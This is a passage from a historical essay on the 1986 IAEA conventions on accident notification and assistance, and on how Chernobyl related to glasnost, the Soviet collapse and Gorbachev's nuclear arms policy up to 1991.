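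Argentina also regretted the loss of an article under which affected countries would have sent their measurements to the IAEA to share with others. The loss mattered because pooled measurements can reveal the path of a radioactive cloud even when the government responsible stays silent, as the Soviet government had when Sweden detected radiation on 28 April.

Article 11 allows either party to a dispute about the treaty to take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice if they cannot settle it within a year, but any party can opt out by a declaration. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that the Soviet Union, the United States, China, France and more than thirty others did so. Britain was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states that did not. Because the Soviet Union had opted out, a country that received a late warning from Moscow could protest but could not sue under the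 treaty.

Even so, the Notification Convention had some depth in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. Sweden's expert observed that it contained binding obligations of a kind no multilateral treaty had contained before. The United States gave up little by promising a warning, while the promise was a larger departure from past practice for the Soviet Union, though Gorbachev had proposed such a system himself.

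### Weapons and the pledge of the five

The longest dispute in Vienna was about accidents with nuclear weapons. On 11 August, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that states report any nuclear accident or radiological emergency under their control that might matter to other states, without limiting the duty to listed facilities. Iran also submitted a version that named weapons and weapon tests. After the joint proposal failed, Mexico suggested that states at least agree not to act against the convention's purposes in accidents the list did not cover, and Spain tried a text that left the weapon states some discretion, but these also failed.

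According to the IAEA record, the American expert was under instructions until the day before the meeting ended to oppose any reference to weapons activities, even an implicit one. His government cited national security and argued that weapons accidents and testing hazards were not a large enough danger to the public to need detailed treaty duties. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the weapon states would have virtually nothing to report, and that nobody was asking for military secrets, only for immediate notice. His reply answers the argument about probability, but not entirely the one about security. U.S. policy was to neither confirm nor deny where it kept nuclear weapons, and even a bare notice of an accident would have revealed one location.

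Iran's expert blamed two countries, probably the United States and the Soviet Union, for blocking wider coverage. Australia's expert said that three of the five weapon states had favoured the widest coverage from the beginning. China and France had argued for it openly, and Britain's expert said that her government already intended to report weapons accidents.

On the last day van Gorkom found a compromise, which became Article 3. Under it, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. The word "may" imposes no duty, and governments were already free to give such notice. But the weapon states could now promise to give notice under the article, and van Gorkom appealed to them to do so at the September session. All five did, and the Los Angeles Times reported that they pledged to disclose any weapons accident that seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country.

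It is uncertain how firmly the pledge binds the five states. When India ratified the treaty, it declared that the treaty had "serious and inherent defects", but that it was joining because of the five states' solemn assurances, which it considered as valid as other international commitments. Egypt and Sri Lanka also declared that they read the treaty in the light of the pledge. These three countries had some legal support, since in 1974 the International Court of Justice had held France to its leaders' public statements that it would stop nuclear testing in the atmosphere. But the five had chosen their words carefully. The American expert called his government's promise voluntary and a matter of national policy, which suggests that Washington did not mean to create a legal duty. Britain was the most definite, affirming in writing when it ratified in 1990 that it would in practice notify the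 IAEA and affected states of such accidents.

### Help on request

The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) turned many of the model terms of 1984 into treaty law. It took effect on 26 February 1987. A party that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation, even if the accident happened in another country. It can also ask others to treat its injured or temporarily take in evacuees.

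A state that receives a request for assistance must answer promptly, but it may refuse. According to the IAEA's summary of the treaty, each state decides whether it can help, how much and on what terms. The parties must also tell the agency which experts, equipment and materials they could provide, within the limits of their capabilities. The agency can then match a request to an offer without contacting every government.

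The text the experts adopted, printed in full in the IAEA document, keeps the host in overall charge, as the 1984 terms did. Foreign staff must respect local law and stay out of domestic affairs, and either side can ask to end the arrangement. No team can enter a country without its consent. A government as secretive as the Soviet one in April 1986 could sign such a treaty without fearing that an accident would open its plants to foreigners.

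Helpers may offer their services free or ask for their costs, and the treaty urges them to consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. The host must shield their staff from arrest and lawsuits over what they do on duty, and must exempt them from taxes. If helpers injure someone or damage property, the host cannot sue them and must handle other people's claims. It must also compensate them for their own dead and injured and for lost equipment. These rules on claims and compensation do not apply where an individual caused the harm by wilful misconduct.

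Argentina's expert thought this was one-sided, because the drafters had put a commercial service contract into international law and made a country already suffering from an accident responsible for its helpers' losses as well. The American expert replied that it would be easier for the United States to offer help if countries accepted all these provisions. Both had a point, since a government that sends engineers to a burning reactor will worry about lawsuits, but the provisions leave the bill with the country least able to pay it. The drafters allowed states to opt out of the sections on immunities and claims. Algeria has opted out of important parts of both, according to the IAEA's list of reservations, and Australia has opted out of the main immunities, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

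Luxembourg, which had no nuclear plants but had a large French one near its border, raised a harder objection, which concerned the rules on costs. If an accident in one country contaminated another, the country that caused it could send help and then charge the other for that help. Luxembourg's expert called this unacceptable and doubted that his government would sign. According to an IAEA conference paper, a proposed amendment to the September session's final document would have asked the agency's director general to explore an emergency fund for developing countries, but the treaty itself provides no money.

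The IAEA listed 128 parties in November 2023. Liberia, Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan have joined since, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, which brings the total to 131.

### Four accidents under the treaties

If the Notification Convention had been in force in April 1986, Chernobyl would have met all the conditions of Article 1, but it is harder to say when the Soviet Union would have had to notify other countries. Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in September, told the conference that the delay had come from a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. That could excuse the delay on 26 April at most. By 27 April the government was evacuating Pripyat, and the cloud had reached Vilnius, less than 200 kilometres from Poland. Article 1 applies even if a release only "may" cross a border, so the Soviet Union would have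 had to warn its neighbours that day at the latest.

Such a warning would have come about a day before the TASS announcement and would have had to contain far more information. But a government determined to stay silent could still have claimed that the release was insignificant for other countries and opted out of any court's jurisdiction. When asked what difference the treaty would have made, Blix replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". He was right about the law, but the Politburo lacked accurate reports on the first morning, and a legal obligation could not have changed that. Under the Assistance Convention, the Soviet government could have asked for help but would not have had to accept any.

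The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in southern Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bomber's hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over farmland. A similar accident today would fall outside the duty, however far the plutonium drifted, because the duty applies only to listed sources, such as reactors, fuel facilities and medical sources. Notification would depend only on the pledge made by the country that owned the bomb. If a reactor leaked on a submarine that also carried nuclear missiles, the duty would apply to the reactor. The Assistance Convention covers any nuclear accident or radiological emergency, so Spain could use it to ask for help with a contaminated field.

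If a plant in the middle of a large country releases a dangerous amount of iodine, the government may have to evacuate thousands of people, but it has no duty to notify anyone abroad if no significant amount could reach another state. Three Mile Island probably would not have required a notice, since the nearest foreign territory was hundreds of kilometres away, although the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave. Under the Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal, that advice might have been enough to require one. Italy and Saudi Arabia declared on joining that states should report every accident, even one with purely domestic effects.

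One practical reason to agree with them is that a government can rarely be sure in the first hours where the wind will take a release, and if it waits until it is sure, the warning will come too late. Australia's expert urged states to interpret Article 1 with a presumption in favour of notifying, which is sensible advice but only one country's reading of the text.

Finally, the operators may lose control of a reactor and regain it before anything escapes. The duty to notify then applies only while a release is likely and could reach another country. Once the danger has passed, no article requires the state to explain what went wrong. Yet a near miss can be more useful to other operators than an accident. The physicists who started up the Ignalina reactor in 1983 found that lowering the control rods could briefly strengthen the reaction. Sharing this finding might have prevented the explosion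 at Chernobyl. The treaties would have improved the warning that Sweden received after the explosion, but because nothing had escaped at Ignalina, neither would have required the Soviet Union to tell anyone about the finding, including its own staff at Chernobyl.

### What the negotiators left out

Western European governments put their losses, mostly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Soviet Union refused to consider compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for deciding who was liable. The first argument was self-serving, because Moscow had withheld measurements that might have allowed its neighbours to set narrower restrictions, and had given secret orders to dilute contaminated meat. The second was closer to the truth, because the Soviet Union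 did not belong to either of two older treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, which made the operator of a nuclear plant liable for damage, up to a limit, without proof of fault.

General international law offered another route. Australia's expert cited Principle 21 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, under which states must ensure that activities they control do not damage the environment of other states. Van Gorkom said that the new treaties were not meant to weaken existing obligations to warn and to help. But a claimant would have needed a court with authority over the Soviet Union, and the disputes clause of the Notification Convention covers only disputes about that treaty's meaning and application. No state is known to have brought a formal claim against Moscow. Governments with reactors may also have hesitated to set a precedent that others could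 later use against them.

Austria's expert called for urgent action on liability and on compensation for victims abroad. In 1988 states took a modest step by adopting a Joint Protocol that linked the Paris and Vienna conventions. If a plant in a country that belongs to one convention harms people in a country that belongs to the other, the victims can claim as though both countries belonged to the same one. The IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026) lists the protocol separately from the Vienna Convention, because a state must accept it in addition to one of the two conventions. The protocol would not have helped the Swedish reindeer herders, because it gave no rights against a country outside both conventions.

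The treaties also set no binding standards for reactor safety, and neither gives the IAEA a right to enter a plant before or after an accident. A draft in an IAEA conference paper would have asked all states to examine such standards for existing and new plants in time for the 1987 General Conference. It also mentioned that it would be desirable for specialised agency staff to verify that states observed them. In a closing resolution, the IAEA's General Conference said it was convinced that the subject of cooperation on nuclear safety "has not yet been exhausted". Blix said that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards and carry out more of its voluntary reviews.

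No article in either treaty limits the building or running of reactors. In the preambles, the parties say they wish to strengthen cooperation in the "safe development and use of nuclear energy", so they took further development for granted. Some delegations wanted the accident to lead to restraint, though mostly in weapons, but the treaties included none of their points. Iran proposed a preamble expressing regret over the spread of nuclear arsenals and the radioactivity released by tests. Sweden's expert said that promises to report weapons accidents did not make a comprehensive test ban any less necessary. Finland's expert also stressed the importance of a ban, and Cuba's expert hoped for "a chain reaction" leading to the abolition of nuclear weapons.

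## Glasnost and nuclear arms, 1986 to 1991

The treaties of September 1986 did not require any government to seek less nuclear power or fewer nuclear weapons. The best evidence that Chernobyl changed a government's aims comes from the Soviet Union. In the five years after the accident, Soviet newspapers and the parliament began to criticise the state openly, and Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors and gave up missiles that his predecessors had insisted on keeping. But he had begun to pursue both greater openness and arms control before the reactor exploded.

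### What opened, and when

Gorbachev was already using the word glasnost, meaning greater openness in public information and debate, before he took power in March 1985. He probably wanted this openness to increase gradually. In Hot Air's *Did Chernobyl cause the Soviet Union to collapse?* (2013), the historian Kate Brown describes him as a believer in the Soviet system who imagined an honest discussion of the country's problems in newspapers and workplaces. Officials could have set the subjects and pace of such a discussion, but they had no control over the timing of a reactor explosion.

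At first the accident made the leadership less open. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*, Gorbachev's television speech of 14 May largely left out his earlier calls for openness about the country's failings. He dismissed complaints about a lack of information as contrived and claimed that American officials had taken ten days to inform Congress about Three Mile Island.

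The change came over the summer and autumn. The historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that the leadership allowed the Soviet media to seriously debate nuclear dangers for the first time. In September 1986 a literary journal printed Gubarev's *Sarcophagus*, a play about dying patients in a radiation clinic. Gubarev was the *Pravda* journalist whose letter to the Central Committee about Pripyat was still secret.

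Zubok dates Gorbachev's decision to liberalise Soviet politics more widely to the same September, but attributes it mainly to the economy, which was not improving. Gorbachev blamed local party and government offices and wanted supporters outside the party. The accident probably added to his frustration. On 3 July, according to Chernyaev's notes, he complained that scientists and ministers had always assured the Politburo that everything was under control and had expected it to look up to them as gods. Dolgikh blamed the "super-secretiveness" of the weapons ministry. In a later essay, *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, Zubok calls Gorbachev's attack on the atomic establishment unfair, because nuclear science was one of the few world-class Soviet fields. The July session still gave Gorbachev a concrete argument for openness inside the state, since secrecy about the Leningrad accident had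 endangered the staff at Chernobyl.

Moscow was more open about a submarine accident in October 1986 than it had been about Chernobyl. On 3 October, missile fuel leaked and exploded in a launch tube of the Soviet submarine K-219, north of Bermuda. The submarine carried 16 ballistic missiles and about 30 nuclear warheads, and it later sank. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Moscow told the Americans, issued a public statement and received offers of help. A week earlier in Vienna, the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to report weapons accidents that might affect others. Moscow was open partly out of prudence, since American forces would almost certainly notice a burning submarine near their coast and Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Iceland. But in April the Politburo had also known that foreigners would detect the cloud from Chernobyl, and it had told them almost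 nothing.

### What stayed secret

Soviet authorities released data on health and contamination last. In June 1986 the health ministry classified information on patients' treatment and clean-up workers' radiation doses. A year later, military medical authorities told doctors not to record a soldier's work at Chernobyl if his dose had been too low to cause acute radiation sickness. Some of these soldiers later needed this record to claim a pension or treatment.

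About 600,000 people took part in the clean-up between 1986 and 1990. In October 1986 a group of them wrote to *Pravda* from a sanatorium near Kharkiv. They had no winter clothes, their doctors knew little about radiation sickness, and they had not received the housing and money that officials had promised. The editor passed the letter to the Politburo. According to the National Security Archive, the Central Committee called the group's treatment "unacceptably heartless" in a resolution signed by Gorbachev and demanded immediate action. The leaders were willing to listen to such a complaint, but they dealt with it privately.

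On 23 June 1986, the Politburo's working group also secretly allowed children and pregnant women to return to 237 settlements where their dose in the first year would not exceed 10 rem, according to a protocol in the National Security Archive's collection. That was twice the annual limit for American radiation workers. Parents did not know the figure, so they could not weigh the risk.

The state's hydrometeorological committee had mapped radiation levels across Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia by July 1987, but Soviet newspapers did not publish detailed contamination maps until early 1989. These showed heavy caesium deposits far outside the evacuated 30-kilometre zone, including in the Mogilev region of Belarus and the Bryansk region of Russia. People had continued to farm there for the three years since the accident. The deputy prosecutor general later told Yaroshinskaya that between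 1986 and 1989 farms in the affected zones had produced 47,500 tonnes of meat and 2 million tonnes of milk with contamination above the permitted level.

In some respects foreigners still knew more than Soviet citizens. In November 1988 the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev that this was illogical. He complained that officials were obstructing publication of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account by Grigory Medvedev, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the response to the accident. A Moscow journal printed it the following year. According to the Andrei Sakharov Foundation, Sakharov argued that people worried about nuclear power should demand complete safety instead of a ban, and he considered openness a condition of safety.

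Partly free elections in March 1989 brought the subject into parliament. Yaroshinskaya won a seat for Zhytomyr, a Ukrainian city 86 miles from the plant, and the writer and doctor Yuri Shcherbak won one in Kyiv. When the new Congress of People's Deputies met in May, state television broadcast its sessions live, so deputies from the contaminated regions could address the whole country. In April 1990 the Supreme Soviet, the standing parliament, debated the accident and approved a programme of resettlement and aid.

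Even then, deputies did not receive the secret protocols of 1986 until after the failed coup of August 1991. When Yaroshinskaya tried to copy them that December, an official told her that she needed permission from the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, had already banned it. She made copies at the offices of the newspaper *Izvestia* and later replaced one original in her safe with its copy. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that *Izvestia* published secret Politburo minutes in April 1992, four months after the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

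Most of this opening came with the elections and a freer press, which also let Soviet citizens discuss Stalin's terror and the war in Afghanistan. Chernobyl gave millions of people a practical reason to use the new freedom, because they wanted to know whether their milk was safe.

### The accident and the Soviet collapse

Environmental protest was less dangerous than nationalist protest, and in Ukraine it often led to nationalist protest. Shcherbak helped to found Green World, an environmental association, at the end of 1987. Some of its members later helped create Rukh, the popular movement that held its first congress in September 1989 and later campaigned for independence. Also in September 1989, the Belarusian Popular Front organised a protest march called the Chernobyl Way. Activists in both republics argued that Moscow had built the plant, hidden the measurements and left local people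 to live with the results. In 1989 a group of clean-up workers in Ukraine, led by Grigory Lepin, tried to set up an association across the Soviet Union to monitor the clean-up and how local officials spent the money for it. The party committee in Kyiv reported to Moscow on Lepin and listed his three party reprimands.

Gorbachev gave the accident a much larger role. In *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (2006), he wrote that "even more than my launch of perestroika", it was "perhaps the main cause" of the Soviet Union's collapse. A newspaper version has "the real cause" instead. He argued that Chernobyl, more than anything else, made so much more freedom of expression possible that the old system could no longer continue. But he also wrote that glasnost was already established policy in April 1986 and that the Politburo had concealed nothing. If that were true, it would be hard to explain why the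 accident discredited the leadership so badly. Gorbachev also had an interest in blaming the collapse on the accident rather than on his own decisions.

Zubok calls the accident a major factor in the Soviet collapse, though not the only one. He cites its cost and the damage to Gorbachev's authority, since Gorbachev waited until 14 May to address the country and Ryzhkov led the response. The clean-up cost 3 billion roubles in the first month, and by early 1989 Ryzhkov put the total at about 8 billion. That was a serious expense, but it was less than one per cent of the Soviet state budget over those three years, which exceeded 400 billion roubles a year. A sharp fall in the price of oil, the main Soviet export, also hurt the budget in 1986. In his earlier essay, Zubok blamed the budget crisis of the late 1980s on the Stalinist economic model and on gross errors by Gorbachev's government.

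The independence movements also had older causes. Gillham (2025), in *Was Chernobyl the Catalyst for the Soviet Union's Collapse?*, argues that the disaster gave them a rallying point, which fits Ukraine and Belarus well. But Lithuania was the first republic to declare independence, in March 1990, and its main grievance was the Soviet annexation of 1940. The accident had some influence even there, since protesters formed a human chain around the RBMK plant at Ignalina in September 1988. Chernobyl was probably one of several causes of the collapse, and it mattered most where contaminated land added to existing distrust of Moscow.

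### What Soviet leaders said about nuclear war

Some who think Chernobyl changed Soviet arms policy argue that the accident made nuclear war easier to imagine. An analysis in The Washington Post adds that learning about the faulty reactor made Gorbachev distrust the secretive military-industrial complex and doubt its ability to sustain an arms race. It concludes that the accident strengthened his commitment to arms control, which led to the missile treaty of 1987 and the strategic arms treaty of 1991.

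Soviet leaders compared the accident to war. In late May 1986 Gorbachev told Soviet diplomats in a closed speech that world war was an absolute evil and nobody could win it. On 5 June he told the Politburo that one or two more accidents like Chernobyl would be worse than "a total nuclear war" (Chernyaev, 1986, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*). On 3 July he and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, likened the accident to a weapon of mass destruction. Sokolov added that inspectors had found bad radiation conditions on submarines and poor storage of nuclear warheads.

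These remarks are weaker evidence on arms policy than they seem. In June, Gorbachev was demanding that ministries take responsibility for the clean-up, and he exaggerated for effect. A full nuclear war would have killed far more people than two reactor accidents. In July he was arguing about reactor design. No one in either set of notes proposes giving up a weapon because of Chernobyl.

Zubok reports that in the summer of 1986 Gorbachev told Richard Nixon, the former American president, that a country could gain nothing by constantly arming against a weaker rival. The weaker side, he said, could detonate all its nuclear devices on its own soil, killing itself at once and its enemy slowly. The argument depends on fallout spreading across borders, as it had just done after Chernobyl. It is an argument against seeking nuclear superiority, though it would also justify keeping a small arsenal.

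Soviet leaders later described the accident's effect on them more emphatically. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, wrote that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev wrote in 2006 that it had opened his eyes like nothing else, and that a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain a hundred Chernobyls. But by then both men were defending policies that many Russians blamed for the collapse of the Soviet Union. In his 2011 article, Gorbachev drew lessons about reactor safety, renewable energy, transparency and terrorism, but did not mention cuts in the superpowers' arsenals.

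Gorbachev's speech of 14 May 1986 is the best evidence that Chernobyl did not suddenly change his views on foreign policy. In the Russian text, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)* (1986), he called the accident another warning that the nuclear age required new political thinking. He then said it had strengthened the leadership's conviction that the foreign policy of the February congress, held before the accident, was right.

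Gorbachev had wanted nuclear disarmament for at least some months before the accident. He knew the research on nuclear winter, which predicted that smoke from burning cities would cool the earth. In November 1985 he and Reagan declared in Geneva that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, places that proposal in the context of an American build-up of more accurate long-range missiles.

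Gorbachev's scientific advisers had already been thinking about deep cuts. The American physicist Garwin (2025) recalls discussing reductions to 2,000 and then 1,000 warheads on each side with Evgeny Velikhov, when the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States 20,000. Velikhov later advised Gorbachev on arms and on Chernobyl. Western activists may also have helped. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) says the American campaign for a nuclear freeze impressed Gorbachev's circle because it showed them a political force opposed to the American arms industry.

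Zubok nevertheless gives Chernobyl an important place. He argues that before the accident Gorbachev saw disarmament mainly as a way to improve relations with the West so that he could reform the economy, and that afterwards he treated it as a moral duty and part of a new world order. This has some merit, because the January plan was less of a break with the past than it looked. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and the diplomat Georgy Kornienko wrote it, and both believed in strict parity. Arms control professionals like them thought that the United States needed nuclear weapons more than the Soviet Union did, so abolition would have suited Moscow. If Chernobyl changed Gorbachev's thinking, he should have been more willing afterwards to make concessions without an equal return.

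However, Gorbachev's thinking may already have gone further than the plan. His aide Chernyaev wrote in his 1986 diary (translated by the National Security Archive) that Gorbachev had realised "nobody is going to attack us even if we disarm totally." The entry appears to concern the January proposal. If Gorbachev believed this, he had little reason to count every missile, regardless of Chernobyl.

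### The test moratorium and the Stockholm inspections

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, nearly nine months before the accident. Gorbachev extended the moratorium by three months in January 1986 and invited the United States to join. After an American test in April, Moscow announced it no longer considered itself bound. In the speech of 14 May, Gorbachev extended the moratorium to 6 August, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing. In August he extended it again, to 1 January 1987.

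Of all the steps, the May extension is the most closely connected to the accident. The government could have resumed testing but chose not to, and Gorbachev cited the heightened concern about nuclear matters as a reason. But a nuclear test three weeks after Chernobyl would also have been a propaganda disaster for the Soviet Union. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that linking the extension to the accident was "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage".

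The moratorium still put the Soviet military at a disadvantage, because the United States kept testing. FBIS (1986), the American government service that monitored foreign media, found hints in August that the Soviet military was uneasy. The party official Vadim Zagladin publicly called the moratorium a "risky step". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok cites, credits the international disarmament movement with the idea for the moratorium and with its continuation after the United States refused to join. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, so any effect Chernobyl had on this policy lasted less than a year.

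The Stockholm talks had a more lasting result. Thirty-five states from Europe and North America had been negotiating there since 1984 on how to make surprise attacks less likely. The agreement of September 1986 required them to announce large military exercises in advance. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an on-site inspection, and the host could not refuse, though no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. Zubok notes that the Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site inspection of its conventional forces. Akhromeyev and other commanders tried to resist but gave way under pressure from Gorbachev.

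Zubok links this decision to Gorbachev's determination after Chernobyl but quotes no document in which anyone makes that link. Gorbachev had been moving towards inspection before the accident. In November 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985), he departed from a prepared speech to suggest that a test ban might allow some form of international verification. He also wanted a missile treaty, which the Americans would not sign without inspections.

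Soviet policy on reactors casts further doubt on the connection. In the same month as the Stockholm agreement, the Soviet Union signed two treaties in Vienna that gave foreigners no right to enter a nuclear power plant. It first accepted compulsory inspections for military exercises, where it could gain Western confidence in return. If the accident had taught the leadership that secrecy itself was dangerous, the first such inspections would probably have covered reactors.

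### Reykjavik, the risk reduction centres and the missile treaty

In August 1986 Gorbachev thought of holding an early summit with Reagan. He proposed it in a letter in September, and the two met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. Gorbachev no longer insisted on counting the British and French arsenals with the American one. He also offered to halve the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles, including the heavy ones that worried Washington most. Because the Soviet Union had more of these than the United States, it would have lost more, an unequal concession of the kind the January plan had avoided.

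While preparing for the summit, however, Gorbachev justified the offer to his colleagues mainly on economic grounds. According to Zubok, he warned that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are at the limit of our capabilities". He also feared that Japan and West Germany would add their strength to America's. The accident had made money tighter, but in 2006 Gorbachev denied that the cost of the clean-up had stopped the arms race, and pointed out that he had made his January proposal before the accident.

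Missile defence was another cause. In 1983 Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences, some of them in space, against Soviet missiles. Gorbachev feared it, but even before Chernobyl he had begun to doubt the threat. In March 1986 he asked the Politburo whether they should "just stop being afraid of the SDI". Soviet designers thought they could counter it for a tenth of what it would cost the Americans. At Reykjavik, Reagan proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by 1996, and Gorbachev agreed on condition that the United States did not test parts of the system in space. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

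Zubok takes this as proof that Gorbachev's learning had strict limits, because an offer confined to medium-range missiles would probably have succeeded. The Politburo's discussion after the Reykjavik summit supports Zubok's view. Gorbachev told his colleagues that pacifism must not spread in the armed forces and that "we should not touch our allocations for defense". He said that the summit had brought them to a new level of understanding about disarmament, but he was still protecting the military budget six months after the accident.

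In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which would send each other notices of missile launches and other messages over a dedicated link. The agreement was procedural and removed no weapons. The US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted the idea for several years, and Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed at Geneva in November 1985 to have experts study it. Chernobyl may have made it easier to argue for rapid notification, but the proposal for the centers predated the accident.

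The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was deep by the measure of Downs and colleagues, because neither side would have scrapped these missiles alone.

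The Soviet Union also gained from the treaty. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and the Kremlin feared them more than any other weapon. In the summer of 1986, Soviet military experts proposed giving up the SS-20, the main Soviet missile in this class, in exchange for the removal of the Pershing IIs. Gorbachev promised his support, although much of the military establishment objected. In February 1987 he separated the issue from missile defence, which made the treaty possible.

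Some of Gorbachev's concessions went beyond that bargain. At a meeting with the US secretary of state, George Shultz, in April 1987, he agreed to scrap the SS-23, a new missile whose range in Soviet tests was 450 kilometres, too short for the treaty to cover. Soviet commanders were furious. Zubok attributes such decisions to Gorbachev's reformist zeal and his unusual freedom from domestic opposition. When a young West German landed a light aircraft beside the Kremlin in May 1987, Gorbachev accused the military's leaders of incompetence and replaced many of them. He had made a similar accusation against the nuclear ministries the previous July. Chernobyl may therefore have influenced arms policy by showing Gorbachev how to discredit a powerful institution, as well as by showing him the effects of fallout.

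### Washington, London and Paris

The accident did not lead the Western nuclear powers to reconsider their weapons. On the day Gorbachev extended the moratorium in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said that a testing moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986). The United States continued testing until 1992.

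Some American officials drew the opposite lesson from Gorbachev's. *Chernobyl Shouldn't Poison Atmosphere for Arms Talks* (Tirman, 1986) quotes an unnamed White House aide who saw the accident as proof that trusting Soviet goodwill on arms control was dangerous. Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff was more cautious and treated Chernobyl as a public relations problem. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he called Moscow's handling of the accident a "PR fiasco" but advised against exploiting it too openly, because that might alienate European voters and corner Gorbachev. He expected a surge of anti-nuclear feeling unless the administration acted quickly to lead public opinion, and he sketched an American plan for eliminating nuclear weapons in reply to Gorbachev's.

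Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but he had said so before 1986. His administration also expected to benefit from the strategic arms talks. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, used the talks to reshape the nuclear balance in America's favour. If this is right, the cuts of 1991 are not evidence that Washington had come to value restraint for its own sake.

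Chernobyl changed one part of the American weapons programme, the production of plutonium for bombs at the N Reactor in Hanford, Washington State. Like the RBMK, the N Reactor was a water-cooled graphite reactor without a Western-style containment building. After the accident the Department of Energy ordered outside reviews, and in January 1987 it shut the reactor for safety work. By 1988 the department judged that the country had enough plutonium, so it never restarted production there. The United States kept its existing warheads in service.

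Britain continued its Trident missile submarine programme, laying down the first of the new boats in September 1986. Thatcher told Gorbachev that a world without nuclear weapons was a dangerous fantasy. He wrote to her about Chernobyl at the end of May, in *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986), and asked for an international regime for the "safe development" of nuclear power, which she could support without giving up anything. France went on testing weapons in the Pacific and building reactors at home. Gorbachev decided to leave the British and French arsenals out of the talks, which relieved both governments of pressure to reduce them.

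### Whose aims changed

The stockpiles shrank slowly during these years. The American figures below are official counts that the US government later declassified. The Soviet figures are estimates that researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen published for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 23,317 | 45,000 |
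| 1987 | 23,575 | 43,000 |
| 1988 | 23,205 | 41,000 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 39,000 |
| 1990 | 21,392 | 37,000 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | 35,000 |

The Soviet figures are rough estimates. They fall by an even 2,000 a year, and later estimates put the 1986 Soviet total nearer 40,000. The American total rose in the year after Chernobyl, and more than half of its net fall came in 1991, after the Warsaw Pact had broken up. At the end of the period, the two countries still had more than 50,000 warheads between them.

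Gorbachev's aims changed in these years, in Nye's sense of reordering goals. He stopped treating parity with the United States as essential and accepted unequal cuts. The change had begun by January 1986, before the accident, and no Politburo document shows that Chernobyl caused a particular concession. The accident probably made him more determined and weakened the people who might have stopped him. It may have brought some decisions forward by months, but its separate effect is impossible to measure because economic strain, the Pershing missiles and his own convictions all pushed in the same direction.

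Few of the people who carried out Gorbachev's policy shared his conversion. When Akhromeyev presented a new defensive doctrine to the General Staff's academy soon after Reykjavik, some officers muttered about treason. The policy depended on a general secretary who could overrule or dismiss them, and it did not last long after he left office. By the time Zubok wrote his essay, Russian doctrine allowed the first use of nuclear weapons even against a conventional attack, and he thought the new consensus in Moscow was closer to Thatcher's views than to Gorbachev's.

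Gorbachev never gave up nuclear power. In his May 1986 speech he said that it was hard to imagine the future world economy without it. A CIA report summarised by the National Security Archive found that the accident had eliminated only four or five of the 35 reactors the Soviet Union planned to build between 1986 and 1990. The agency wrongly expected public opposition to have only a weak effect. By 1990 protests had halted several projects, including an almost finished plant in Crimea, and Ukraine's parliament had voted to stop building new reactors.

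The parliaments of the two republics that Chernobyl had contaminated most also took positions on nuclear weapons. In its declaration of sovereignty of July 1990, Ukraine's parliament promised not to accept, produce or acquire them. Belarus's declaration, eleven days later, set the goal of making the republic a nuclear-free zone. For many deputies Chernobyl was a strong reason to make these promises, though a republic that wanted independence also had good reason to want Moscow's missiles off its territory. The promises required little action while Moscow controlled the weapons. When the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, thousands of warheads were still in Ukraine, which gave up the last of them only in 1996, after long bargaining over compensation and security assurances.

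## Safety reviews and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1986 to 2000

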